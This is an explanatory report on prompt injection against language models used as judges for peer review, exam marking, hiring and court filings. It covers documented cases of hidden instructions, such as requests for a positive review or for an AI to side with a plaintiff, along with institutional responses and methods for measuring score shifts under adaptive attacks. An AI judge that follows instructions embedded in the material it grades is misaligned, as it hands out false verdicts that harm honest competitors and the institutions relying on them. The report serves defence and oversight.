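# Prompt injection in evaluation by language models: the risk that defences leave and the case for human checks

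## How a language model grades a text, and how the text can interfere

Organisations now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to assess writing as well as to produce it. A model may mark exam essays, review scientific papers, sort job applications or score the answers of another model. A model doing this work is a judge, and its verdict may be a score, a ranking, a written review, or a recommendation to accept or reject. Prompt injection is text inside the material being judged that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a student may add a line to an essay telling the grader to give full marks, and the model may give full marks because of that line.

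The usual name for the practice, "LLM-as-a-judge", goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a cheaper substitute for the people who rate chatbots, and described three ways a model could do the job: scoring a single answer, picking the better of two, or grading with a reference solution. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That figure explains much of the method's appeal, but it comes from ordinary chatbot answers that nobody had written to sway the judge.

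### One input, two authors

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 studies, define a judge as a function. In slightly simplified notation,

R = P(X, C)

where X is the text or texts to be judged, C is the context (the task, the criteria, perhaps some worked examples), P is the model and R is the verdict. With one text in X the judge gives an absolute score, with two it gives a comparison, and with more it gives a ranking.

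On paper, then, the rubric and the submission arrive separately. In a running system they usually do not. Software takes a template that the organisation wrote, pastes the submission into a gap in it, and sends the model the result as a single piece of text. A bare-bones template for marking essays might look like this:

```
Mark the essay below from 0 to 10 for accuracy and clarity.
Return only the number.

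--- START OF ESSAY ---
{whatever the candidate submitted}
--- END OF ESSAY ---
```

Suppose the candidate ends an essay on the French Revolution with a sentence about how the grader should mark it. Once the software has filled the gap, the model receives the examiner's sentence about marking, then the essay, then another sentence about marking. A human examiner knows that the candidate wrote the last sentence because it is on the candidate's paper. The model's only evidence of who wrote it is the order of the words and the two dashed lines, which are also text.

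The software converts the whole text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or parts of words, and the model predicts likely next tokens one at a time until it has produced a verdict. Willison points out in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts running since 2022, that this single sequence of numbers loses any difference between instructions and pasted text. A marker line can make one reading more probable than another but cannot rule the other out. In 2023, Willison got past such markers with an input that did not contain them.

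Real templates look much like the schematic one. Zheng and colleagues published templates that mark the start and end of the answer with plain-text labels. A more recent template, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), adds instructions to treat everything between the markers as the candidate's output and to give a very poor score to anything crafted to score high. This warning is sensible, but the judge reads it as part of the same text as the submission, which may contradict it. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) describes such additions as patches and finds no clear standard way to separate untrusted content from the rest of a judge's prompt.

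Developers of current models have tried to build a firmer defence by dividing the input into roles. Special tags mark which text comes from the system's operator, which from the user and which from an outside source, and the model is trained to give the outside source no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether the model's internal activity reflects these tags. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the tag from that activity. Because the passages were otherwise the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening. Passages written in the style of one role registered as that role at 85% with the right tags, 83% with no tags and 85% with the wrong tags, so the model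 was inferring the role largely from the style of the text.

The same measure also predicted success in 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data. Ye and colleagues report that about 2% of attacks worked where the confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. These rates do not apply to judges, because the attacks targeted agents with tools. The mechanism probably does apply, because a judge relies on the same kind of model to distinguish the same two sorts of text.

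### Where the term comes from

Willison (2022) coined the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, based on examples from Riley Goodside. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence containing an instruction to ignore the request and output something else, and GPT-3 followed that instruction. The name alludes to SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a visitor types a database command into a form field, such as a username box, and careless software runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never runs the entry as a command. Willison hoped for an equivalent solution for language models, but added a note the following year that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture.

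The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since taken much the same view. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison with SQL injection has become dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a similar fix. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token, so techniques that mark some of the text as data add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

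In the earliest cases, the person typing the injection was also the person using the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which someone with no access to the system plants text where the system will later read it, such as a web page or an email. They found that instructions on a page could affect Bing's chat assistant even when the user could not see them. A hidden instruction is an injection that software extracts from a file but a person looking at the page does not see. If nobody reads the submission, an injection in plain view works just as well.

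Almost all prompt injection in evaluation is indirect, since the author of an essay or a CV does not operate the judge. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, distinguish such an author from an intruder who tampers with the judge's instructions. Ordinary access controls can keep out the intruder but not the author, who needs only the submission form.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own safety rules, usually by asking for something it should refuse. The user is the adversary in a jailbreak, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an injection as a third party acting against the user or the model's owner. Willison concludes that a filter trained to recognise jailbreaks may let injections through. A request for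 a generous mark, for example, contains nothing that a safety filter would normally look for.

### What is different about evaluation

Most research on prompt injection concerns assistants that read email, browse the web and run programs. Much of the resulting advice is poorly suited to models that grade texts.

One reason is that every author in an evaluation has a stake in the verdict, and the organisation has invited all of them to send in text. To attack an email assistant, by contrast, someone has to want a stranger's data and find a way to get a message in front of the assistant. Authors in an evaluation also know roughly what question the judge will answer and which answer would favour them. Most authors put their names to what they submit, so they can be held to account for an attack, but only if someone looks for it and catches them.

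The organisation also cannot leave the untrusted text out. An assistant summarising search results can skip a suspicious page and use another, but a model grading a submission has to read that submission. Cutting out the suspicious part may be possible, but it changes what is being judged. Refusing to judge the submission amounts to rejecting it, and if the suspicion was mistaken, the result is a false rejection, where a text that should have been accepted was not. In comparisons and rankings, the input may hold several competitors' texts at once, so a sentence in one can affect the verdict on another.

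For defences, the most important difference is that the harm lies in the output itself. A judge may have no private data, no tools, and no possible output except a whole number from 0 to 10, and an injection can still do all the damage its author wants, because 10 is a permitted score. A check on the form of the output cannot distinguish a 10 based on an essay's quality from a 10 caused by an instruction in its last line. Judges are therefore a counterexample to Willison's 2024 claim that the risk from prompt injection is limited if an application has no access to confidential data and cannot trigger actions in the world, though the claim seems right for a translation tool.

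Advice to limit what a system can do therefore gives odd results when the system is a judge. David C recommends fixed safeguards of this kind and cites with approval a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule works well for an assistant reading a stranger's email, but it would leave a judge with the privileges of the author, who has no authority to grade their own work. Meta's "Rule of Two", which Willison discusses, is also hard to apply to a judge. It allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties: reading untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If writing a mark into the official record counts as changing a sensitive system, the judge has all three properties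 and the rule requires supervision, such as human approval. If it does not count, the rule misses the problem.

A request for a higher score also looks harmless. Kurakin and colleagues tested injections whose goals did no obvious damage, because a model might refuse a malicious command by recognising the malice rather than by ignoring instructions in outside text. Models that had done well on public injection tests still followed these harmless-looking instructions when the attacker was strong enough. The targets were again agents with tools, but a request for a higher score is the kind of goal the researchers had in mind, and they name instructions aimed at AI paper reviewers as the example best known from the media.

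### Who gains from a false verdict

| Use | Who writes the text | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Researchers | Researchers with a weak paper | Researchers with better papers; readers |
| Model benchmarks | The model under test | Its developer | Rival developers; customers who trust the ranking |
| Training rewards | The model in training | Often nobody | The developer; later users |
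| Exam marking | Candidates | A candidate with a weak script | Other candidates; universities and employers |
| Job screening | Applicants | An applicant who does not meet the requirements | Better applicants; the employer |
| Court and office triage | Parties, claimants, agencies | Whoever's filing moves up or escapes scrutiny | People further down the queue; the public |

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that injected text that human reviewers would not see strongly influenced every AI reviewing system it tested. In a trial on national school-leaving essays, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that one added instruction raised scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale when the prompt had no protection. David C uses a CV with hidden text, submitted for job screening, as the standard example of prompt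 injection.

Training rewards differ from the other cases in the table because manipulation can arise without anyone planning it or profiting from it. Developers often improve a model by having a judge score its outputs and then adjusting the model to produce more of what scored well. If an output happens to sway the judge, training will reinforce it. The developer ends up with a model that is good at getting high scores from that judge, and may not notice until people use it.

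Hidden text can also be written to avoid a flag rather than to win a high score. Willison imagined journalists using a model to search police reports for misconduct, and a department adding white text on a white background to say that nothing about the incident was suspicious. He doubted that a department would try it, because someone might open the files and notice the hidden text. Courts and offices that sort complaints or claims by machine would face the same risk, and people there may never open a file that isn't flagged.

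### Why a defence that usually works may not be enough

Residual risk is the wrong verdicts we should still expect once all defences are in place. For prompt injection it is unlikely to be zero. David C tells risk owners to assume that no product will remove the problem entirely, and the most recent results support this, although models have improved a great deal. According to Kurakin and colleagues, static attacks, meaning fixed injections written without regard to the defence in use, had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. Attacks carried over from a public contest for human testers now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the injection based on how the defended system responds, still get through. Several leading open-weight models resisted poorly. Anyone can download and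 run these models, so their weakness matters to an exam board that wants to keep scripts on its own machines.

A success rate per attempt can also understate the risk. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attempts, and an author can test attempts on a copy of the judge before submitting. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration, but the author needs to submit only the version that worked. Others can then copy it, and wording that defeats the judge once may well defeat it for everyone who uses it, whereas a human marker's lapses tend to be scattered across the texts.

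Willison concludes that in security a 99% fix is not good enough, since an attacker will find the remaining 1%. This standard seems too strict to apply to every judge. It comes from cases such as the theft of private data, where one success can be a disaster, whereas institutions tolerate some mistakes by human examiners and reviewers. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 submissions contain an injection that would otherwise work, and the defences stop 98% of them, so six get through. Six inflated marks hardly matter on practice essays, but if the 10,000 submissions are competing for 50 grants, the six could take more than a tenth of the money. Each would be a false acceptance, a text accepted when it should have been rejected, and because the number of grants is fixed, each would also displace an applicant who deserved one. David C adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be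 a poor use for a language model.

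## Cases found so far, how common they are, and how institutions responded

The first cases to attract wide attention were in research papers. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported hidden instructions in 17 manuscripts on arXiv, the largest server for preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions, including Waseda University, KAIST, Peking University and Columbia, and most of the papers were in computer science, according to the extract in Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. The instructions were one to three sentences long and were for any AI reader to praise the paper or not mention its weaknesses. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* dates one of the manuscripts to December 2024 and another to January 2025, so their hidden text had been public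 for months before Nikkei's report.

Two more counts came out at about the same time. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports 18 manuscripts. The journal Nature also found 18, with authors at 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Techdirt's *Is Including Hidden AI Prompts In Academic Papers Gaming The Peer Review* (2025). Nikkei's figure of 14 institutions is probably lower because Nikkei counted only the lead authors' institutions, while Nature seems to have counted every author's.

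The authors were easy to catch because arXiv encourages authors to upload their source files, which anyone can download, while conferences receive a finished PDF. In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the computer scientist Nil Mamano shows the formatting commands that hid the text and suggests that the authors forgot to remove them before uploading. In the papers Mamano looked at, the authors had deleted the instructions from later versions, but arXiv keeps the earlier ones.

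Many of the instructions had identical wording. Nature traced some of them to a November 2024 post on X, in which Jonathan Lorraine, a researcher at NVIDIA, compared ChatGPT's reviews of a paper with and without an added line. The shared wording suggests that many authors copied a trick they had seen online rather than devising their own.

Lin cautioned that finding the prompts does not establish how often they changed an outcome, according to the news digest *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026). An instruction in a manuscript can only take effect if a reviewer gives the file to a model, and reviewers who do this against the rules rarely admit it.

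### Court filings

In the spring of 2026, a Brazilian labour court reported that Galileu, an AI tool it uses to read case files, had found hidden passages addressed to an AI in a worker's petition in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará. A regional labour court developed Galileu, and other labour courts now use it. The developer's statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026), reports that Galileu showed the user a prominent alert with the technical details and kept the passages out of its own processing. The judge then examined the passages personally before ruling on 12 May. Because the statement comes from the body that built Galileu, it is not a neutral test of how well the tool detects such text in general.

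The instruction told the model to contest the petition superficially and to leave the documents unchallenged. Contesting a petition is the defendant's job, so the claimant's lawyers may have been targeting the defendant's software rather than the judge's. According to an article published by OAB-MT, the bar association of Mato Grosso, the defendant defaulted, so there was no defence to weaken, and the court upheld part of the claim. The article calls the ruling the first public precedent in Brazil for punishing lawyers over prompt injection.

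More Brazilian cases followed. In June, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) described recent ones in São Paulo and Paraíba as well as Pará. The Supreme Federal Court had its first case in September. According to *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026), the lawyer admitted the strategy and blamed "anguish", and Cristiano Zanin, one of the justices who voted for a fine, denied using AI to write votes. *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) reported that a few days later, apparently in the same case, Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000. The lawyer was defending a man accused over the 8 January 2023 attacks on Brazil's government buildings.

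Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) has gone further and looked for the problem across its files. In August, the court was already using machines bought for AI work to analyse prompt injection, according to the minutes of its technology committee (*Ata da Reuniao da Comissao de tecnologia*, 2026). *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reports that by November the court had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, more than twice Nikkei's total for arXiv.

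The first US decision to punish an attempted prompt injection against a court appears to be *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, issued by the Connecticut Superior Court on 6 August 2026. According to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026), Judge Walter Spader Jr. found the injection without a detector, when he noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper. The space contained tiny white text telling any AI that reviewed the document to agree with the plaintiff, who was acting without a lawyer, and to help reverse a clerk's earlier refusal.

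The hidden text had no effect on the ruling. Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, and Spader denied the motion on its merits from a printed copy, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*. The injection might also have failed against a current chatbot. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes a test in which reporters asked ChatGPT to decide the motion. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff and, when asked, replied that it had noticed the instruction and ignored it. That was a single trial of a crude injection on one system, so it is very weak evidence of whether a better-written one would fail.

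### Journal articles

In October 2026 a Taylor & Francis journal, *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, published an article that still contained instructions to an AI reviewer. Its authors were five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reports that Zeynep Arsel, a professor of marketing at Concordia University in Montreal, spotted the problem and raised it on LinkedIn. Arsel blamed careless reviewers, authors gaming the system, and publishers who leave steps such as the final copyediting to machines.

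The publisher investigated and confirmed on 19 November that it had retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). The authors admitted adding the prompt to a revised manuscript, in white one-point type in the data availability statement, according to a summary in Tomorrow's Publisher of a report by Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research. The journal's production process may then have reset the white text in ordinary type, which would explain how it became readable in print.

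The admission also narrows down what the prompt could have done. If the authors added it only at revision, it cannot have influenced the first round of reviews. It could have influenced a second round only if a reviewer or editor gave the revised file to a model. The paper's acceptance does not show whether the prompt had any effect, because the journal might have accepted the paper without it.

Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a second paper, which is easy to confuse with the first. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who looks for flaws in published research, was searching Google Scholar for injection prompts out of curiosity when he found a preprint on SSRN, another preprint server. He searched the PDF for the word "Ignore", zoomed in, and found a tiny text box inside a figure, in the same colour as the graph behind it. The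 box contained a request for a balanced but ultimately positive review.

The SSRN preprint is a separate case from the retracted article, and Tomorrow's Publisher also treats it as separate. The instruction in the retracted article was in the data statement and survived into print. The preprint had a text box in a figure, and Brown found that the version later published in a journal did not contain it. The wording was also different, and different people found it. The preprint alone doesn't show whether the file sent to reviewers contained the box, so its effect on the journal's decision is unknown.

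### Hiring and exams

Mamano mentions in passing that people already hide prompts in résumés to get through AI screening, and in LinkedIn profiles to fool AI recruiters. The UK cyber security centre also uses a doctored CV as its textbook example, but neither source documents a specific case with a finder, a date and a known result. In Mamano's example from education, it is teachers who hide prompts, in homework assignments, to catch students who use a model. The trial on national school-leaving essays showed that an added instruction can raise marks, but researchers had planted that instruction.

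I would not read much into the difference between these fields and publishing. Anyone can download a preprint and search it, and 404 Media could check the Connecticut filings on the court's website. But only employers and exam boards can search the job applications and exam scripts they hold, and an employer that finds an injection has little reason to tell anyone.

### Why the counts cannot give a rate

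The searches could find only the obvious cases, so the 17 or 18 papers they found on arXiv do not show that the practice is rare. Lin searched arXiv for requests for a positive review and close variants of that phrase. This works well when authors copied a line from social media, but it misses authors who wrote a new sentence and any text that the search engine never indexed. The agreement between several counts adds little evidence, because people who look for the same phrases in the same place will tend to find the same papers.

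A little algebra shows how much is missing. Suppose a search covers N documents, a share p of them contain an injection, and the search finds a proportion d of those. The expected number of finds is

F = N × p × d

and so

p = F / (N × d)

News reports usually give the number of injections found and sometimes the number of documents searched. Nobody can tell from the results alone what share of the injections the search caught, because the ones it missed do not appear in them. Suppose a court finds 40 injections in 100,000 filings. If its search catches 80% of injections, about one filing in 2,000 contains one. If it catches 5%, about one in 125 does.

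F can also be too high. A search for injected phrases will match papers about prompt injection that only quote them, and organisers sometimes add hidden text themselves.

The number of cases found depends as much on where people search as on the phrases they search for. The searches that found 18 manuscripts on arXiv found none on SSRN, PsyArXiv, bioRxiv or medRxiv, and none in peer-reviewed papers listed by Google Scholar as of 7 July 2025. By November 2026, one case was known on SSRN and one in a journal. The practice may have spread since the earlier searches, or those searches may have missed cases. The counts also can't show a trend. The publicity of July 2025 gave anyone still planning to hide a prompt good reason to avoid the stock phrases, so a fall in the number of cases found could mean either fewer injections or better hidden ones.

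An organisation that scans everything it receives can estimate much better how common prompt injection is. It knows N, and it can estimate d by planting test files and counting how many the scan detects. At least one large conference seems to have been scanning by the summer of 2025, judging by the account of an author whose paper it rejected, and the STJ has its own system. If such bodies publish figures, they should include the number of files scanned, the types of hidden text the scan can detect and the number of confirmed finds. The result would still be a minimum for that conference or court, and I see no good way to apply it to another, because the stakes differ and so do authors' beliefs about whether a model will read their text.

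### Rules against the attempt

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) responded within weeks of the arXiv reports. Its 2025 statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), says that submitting a paper with a hidden prompt intended to obtain a favourable review from a language model is scientific misconduct. ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use models for writing reviews, so an author could argue that the prompt would do nothing unless a reviewer broke this rule. The organisers rejected this excuse, reasoning that an author who tries to bribe a reviewer is guilty of misconduct even though reviewers are not supposed to take bribes. They accepted hidden prompts that serve only to detect whether a reviewer is using a model.

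Some authors defended hidden prompts as a way to catch reviewers who break the rules by using models. One author in Nikkei's report withdrew the paper, while another called the prompt a defence against "lazy reviewers", according to Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*. An anonymous author whom Mamano interviewed for the Blog of the APA believed that an earlier paper had failed because of a review written entirely by a model. The other two reviewers had leaned towards acceptance, the suspected reviewer did not answer follow-up questions, and the editors did not replace that reviewer. The author compared the hidden prompt to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who has been stealing it, since nothing happens if nobody breaks the rules.

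The comparison with hot sauce fails, though the grievance may well be justified. Hot sauce exposes the thief, but a prompt that asks for praise produces a review that looks like any other favourable review, so the careless reviewer goes undetected and the author gets a better score. To catch reviewers, the author could have asked the model for something harmless but recognisable, such as a particular made-up reference, and then reported the review that contained it. When Mamano suggested a prompt that did not serve the author's own interests, the author conceded that it would have been the better choice in hindsight, though a reviewer who noticed it could easily get round it. The hot-sauce argument also leaves out the other authors, who are competing for the same places and have done nothing wrong. Where a conference or journal allows its reviewers to use a model, or runs one itself, there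 is no rule-breaking reviewer to catch.

The Connecticut plaintiff made a similar argument and called the hidden text an "audit" of whether the court was really reading the filings. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* quotes the decision at length. After the court ordered the plaintiff to explain the first two filings, the plaintiff filed three more with hidden text or a hidden link and described these additions as jokes. Spader found the conduct incompatible with the certificate of good faith that every filer gives. In the judge's view, a failed attempt is still improper, just as a lie is improper even if its target never reads it.

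ICML and Spader both treat the attempt as the offence, and I think other institutions should do the same. As the cases above show, an investigator can usually establish that the text is there, and often who put it there, but can rarely prove that it changed a verdict, so a rule that required such proof would almost never apply. A technical note from CIJMG (2026), the intelligence centre of the courts in Minas Gerais, distinguishes between filing a petition with errors that a model made up, which may be negligence, and hiding commands in one, which is deliberate and a form of procedural fraud.

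Penalties so far range from desk rejection, in which editors turn a paper down before review, to retraction and fines. Spader imposed no fine. The plaintiff lost the right to file electronically and must now bring paper copies to the clerk's office, while the lawsuit continues. The judge chose this as the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct. The plaintiff objected to 404 Media that faint text on paper could still end up in a scan. That is true, but a clerk would at least have the paper copy.

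Authors should be able to read the rule before they submit. Mamano's interviewee added the prompt without consulting the co-authors, broke no explicit conference policy, and learned that it counted as misconduct only when the paper was rejected. Explicit bans are now spreading, and Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists new South Korean guidelines against hidden prompts. A good rule would cover any instruction meant to influence the judge's verdict, whether or not a person can see it. Otherwise an author could comply by making the same instruction visible. The rule should also specify whether all co-authors are responsible and what happens to the submission.

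### What to do after a detection

An organisation that finds an injection has to decide whether the author broke the rules and whether the verdict is still valid. It helps to answer these questions separately, because a dishonest author may have written a good paper. The steps below are based on what worked and what went wrong in the documented cases.

1. Preserve the file and hold the verdict. Keep the submission exactly as it arrived, before any software cleans or converts it, together with the time of receipt and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Save the text that the judge actually received as well, and its prompt, the model version and the output. Later copies may be useless as evidence. The arXiv authors deleted their prompts from newer versions, and the journal version of Brown's SSRN paper has no text box.

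2. Confirm the finding by eye. Someone should open the original, select all the text, zoom in and look. The law firm Alston & Bird recommends pasting the text of a PDF into a plain text editor, which removes the colours and sizes that hide it. The person checking then has to work out what the text asks for, since a security paper may simply be quoting an attack, and where it came from. At NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, the organisers themselves had inserted hidden prompts to catch reviewers using AI. They had to tell reviewers who noticed not to penalise the papers, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. One researcher feared that some reviewers were rejecting papers because they did not know this. Comparing the reviewer's copy with the file the author uploaded should settle the matter.

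3. Hear the author before deciding on a penalty. Send the author the passage and ask who added it, when, and to which versions, and whether the co-authors knew. In Connecticut the court ordered the plaintiff to explain and then held a hearing, where the plaintiff admitted placing the first prompt deliberately. Taylor & Francis also obtained an admission. Software should not take this step or recommend its outcome. Galileu reported the technical facts and proposed no action, which left the judge to decide what the lawyers had done and to give reasons.

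4. Judge the submission again without the model. The new assessor should work from a printout or a clean copy and should not see the model's verdict. If the author's penalty is automatic rejection, this may look like wasted effort, but comparing the two verdicts is one of the few ways to learn whether an injection in real use caused a flip, meaning that it moved the verdict across the line between reject and accept. A single difference does not prove it, since people and models also disagree about honest texts. If the judge was comparing or ranking several submissions at once, the others in the same input need a fresh verdict as well.

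5. Re-check earlier verdicts from the same source. The Connecticut plaintiff hid text in five filings, and a court that stopped after the first would have missed most of them. Start with the author's other submissions and those of any co-authors who knew. Then search the whole archive for the same wording, because authors copy prompts from one another, and look for the same hiding method too, since that will catch people who changed the words. Any earlier submission that turns up goes back to the first step, including those that the organisation accepted long ago.

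## Testing how far an injection moves a verdict

We can rarely tell from a real case whether an injection changed the verdict, but we can test this by experiment. A tester has the judge grade a text and a copy with an injection added, then compares the two verdicts. The comparison is easy to get wrong, mainly because a judge may score the same text differently each time.

### Setting up the test

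The test needs texts whose quality people have already established, and many of them should be weak, because an injection can only turn a rejection into an acceptance if the judge would otherwise have rejected the text. *Publish to Perish* (2025) used two papers that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had rejected, so that an honest review would probably contain some criticism. GPT-4o reviewed the papers five times without an injection and five times with one, in a new conversation each time so that no review could influence another. For *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), Li, Xu and colleagues had a small model write deliberately poor answers and checked by hand that they were poor. An exam board has better material in scripts that two examiners have already marked. They are real, and if they are unpublished, the judge is unlikely to have seen them in training, whereas conference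 papers and their reviews are often on the public web.

Both copies should go through the same model version, with the same prompt and settings, and enter the system as an author's file would. Pasting the injection straight into the prompt skips the software that extracts text from the file, which may drop a hidden instruction before the judge reads it. Any added text may affect the judge, so a third copy with a meaningless passage of the same length is a useful control. In *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025) found that random text changed the judge's choice in only 1.2% to 1.5% of cases, so they could attribute most of their much larger effects to the content of the injections.

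Then there is the judge's own noise. Testers can reduce it with a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance goes into choosing each token, but hosted models may vary a little even at zero. At least two clean runs are necessary, since the difference between them shows how much movement to expect when nobody has injected anything. If a single score has a standard deviation of s points from run to run, and the tester judges N texts k times in each condition, noise gives the average shift a standard error of about

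s × √(2 / (k × N))

With s = 1, k = 3 and N = 100, this is 0.08, so an average shift of less than about 0.16 could easily be noise. Success rates are less precise. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates between 25% and 43% for four attacks on Claude 3 Opus as a judge, each measured on 200 cases with a margin of error of six or seven points. A test of that size can't distinguish two judges whose true rates differ by three points.

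Runs that crash or stop early should be counted separately. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a spending cap had cut those runs short, and the researchers warn against reading the figure as evidence of robustness.

### The measures, with a worked example

Suppose six essays go to a judge that marks from 0 to 10, with 6 as the pass mark. The numbers are invented.

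| Essay | Examiner's mark | Clean, first run | Clean, second run | With injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| F | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The mean score shift is the average of the injected score minus the clean score. With the first clean run as the baseline, it is (1 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 6, or about 1.7 points. The second clean run differs from the first by an average of only 0.2 points. The mean doesn't show how unevenly the injection worked, and it depends on the mix of texts, because the scores of good texts have little room to rise. For the three failing essays alone, the mean shift is 2.7 points.

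The share of scores raised is four out of six. This measure treats essay A, which gained one point, the same as essay B, which gained four. It is also very noisy, since two of the six scores rose on the second clean run as well.

Most studies calculate the flip rate as the share of texts below the line that reach it once they contain an injection. Essays A, B and C failed on the first clean run, and B and C passed with the injection, so the flip rate is two out of three. But C also passed on the second clean run, so only B's pass is clearly due to the injection. Noise can also push a verdict below the line, so a tester should count crossings in both directions. Selecting texts because they scored low on one run adds to the error, since some of them scored low by chance and would score higher on the next run even without an injection (regression to the mean). Selecting texts by the examiner's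 mark avoids this.

The flip rate also depends heavily on the pass mark, even when the judge and its scores stay the same. If the pass mark were 5, only A and B would have failed on the first run, and both would flip, a rate of 100%. If it were 9, no essay would pass with or without the injection, and the rate would be zero.

A tester can measure how much an injection softens the criticism in a written review by counting the weaknesses listed or measuring the length of that section. Missing objections may sway an editor even if the score has not changed. But the count also varies between runs without an injection, and a shorter list may still contain the one objection that matters.

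Rank agreement shows whether the judge still puts texts in the same order as people do. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. In the example it is 0.99 on the first clean run, 0.94 on the second and 0.34 with the injection. But the correlation can stay high despite serious damage. If an injection added exactly two points to every essay, the order would stay the same but weak essays would pass. If one author in a hundred used an injection to win first prize, the correlation would hardly change.

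An injection may also make a text better or worse, in which case the score ought to change. Li, Xu and colleagues corrected for this by having a separate program rate each answer's quality from 0 to 1 before and after the attack:

corrected shift = 0.1 × (change in score) − (change in quality)

They counted an attack on a score as successful whenever the result was above zero, which is a low threshold. If the added text slightly lowers the quality rating and the judge's score stays the same, the attack still counts as a success.

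The flip rate at the real pass mark is the most useful of these figures for deciding whether to use a judge, as long as the flip rate between two clean runs appears beside it.

### One hundred papers and five judges

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, had five models each review 100 random ICLR 2025 submissions, both accepted and rejected, three times per condition. The injections were in tiny white text at the bottom of the last page. A text parser extracted the papers' contents, and the researchers point out that a system that turns pages into images would not expose the model to this kind of hidden text.

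The experiment used four fixed prompts copied from real manuscripts. The first was a direct command to be positive, the second a request to recommend acceptance, the third a combination of the two, and the fourth a detailed outline of the strengths and minor weaknesses that the review should list. In a separate, iterated attack, a model read the judge's review and rewrote the injection, for up to three rounds. The table gives mean ratings out of 10.

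| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 | 6.38 | 6.07 |
| Direct command | 6.92 | 7.73 | 5.78 | 7.58 | 8.45 |
| Request to accept | 7.07 | 7.99 | 6.55 | 7.17 | 6.96 |
| Command and request combined | 8.94 | 9.86 | 5.93 | 7.84 | 9.61 |
| Detailed outline | 7.71 | 8.45 | 6.97 | 7.19 | 9.05 |
| Iterated, starting from the combined prompt | 9.84 | 10.00 | 6.99 | 8.83 | 9.95 |

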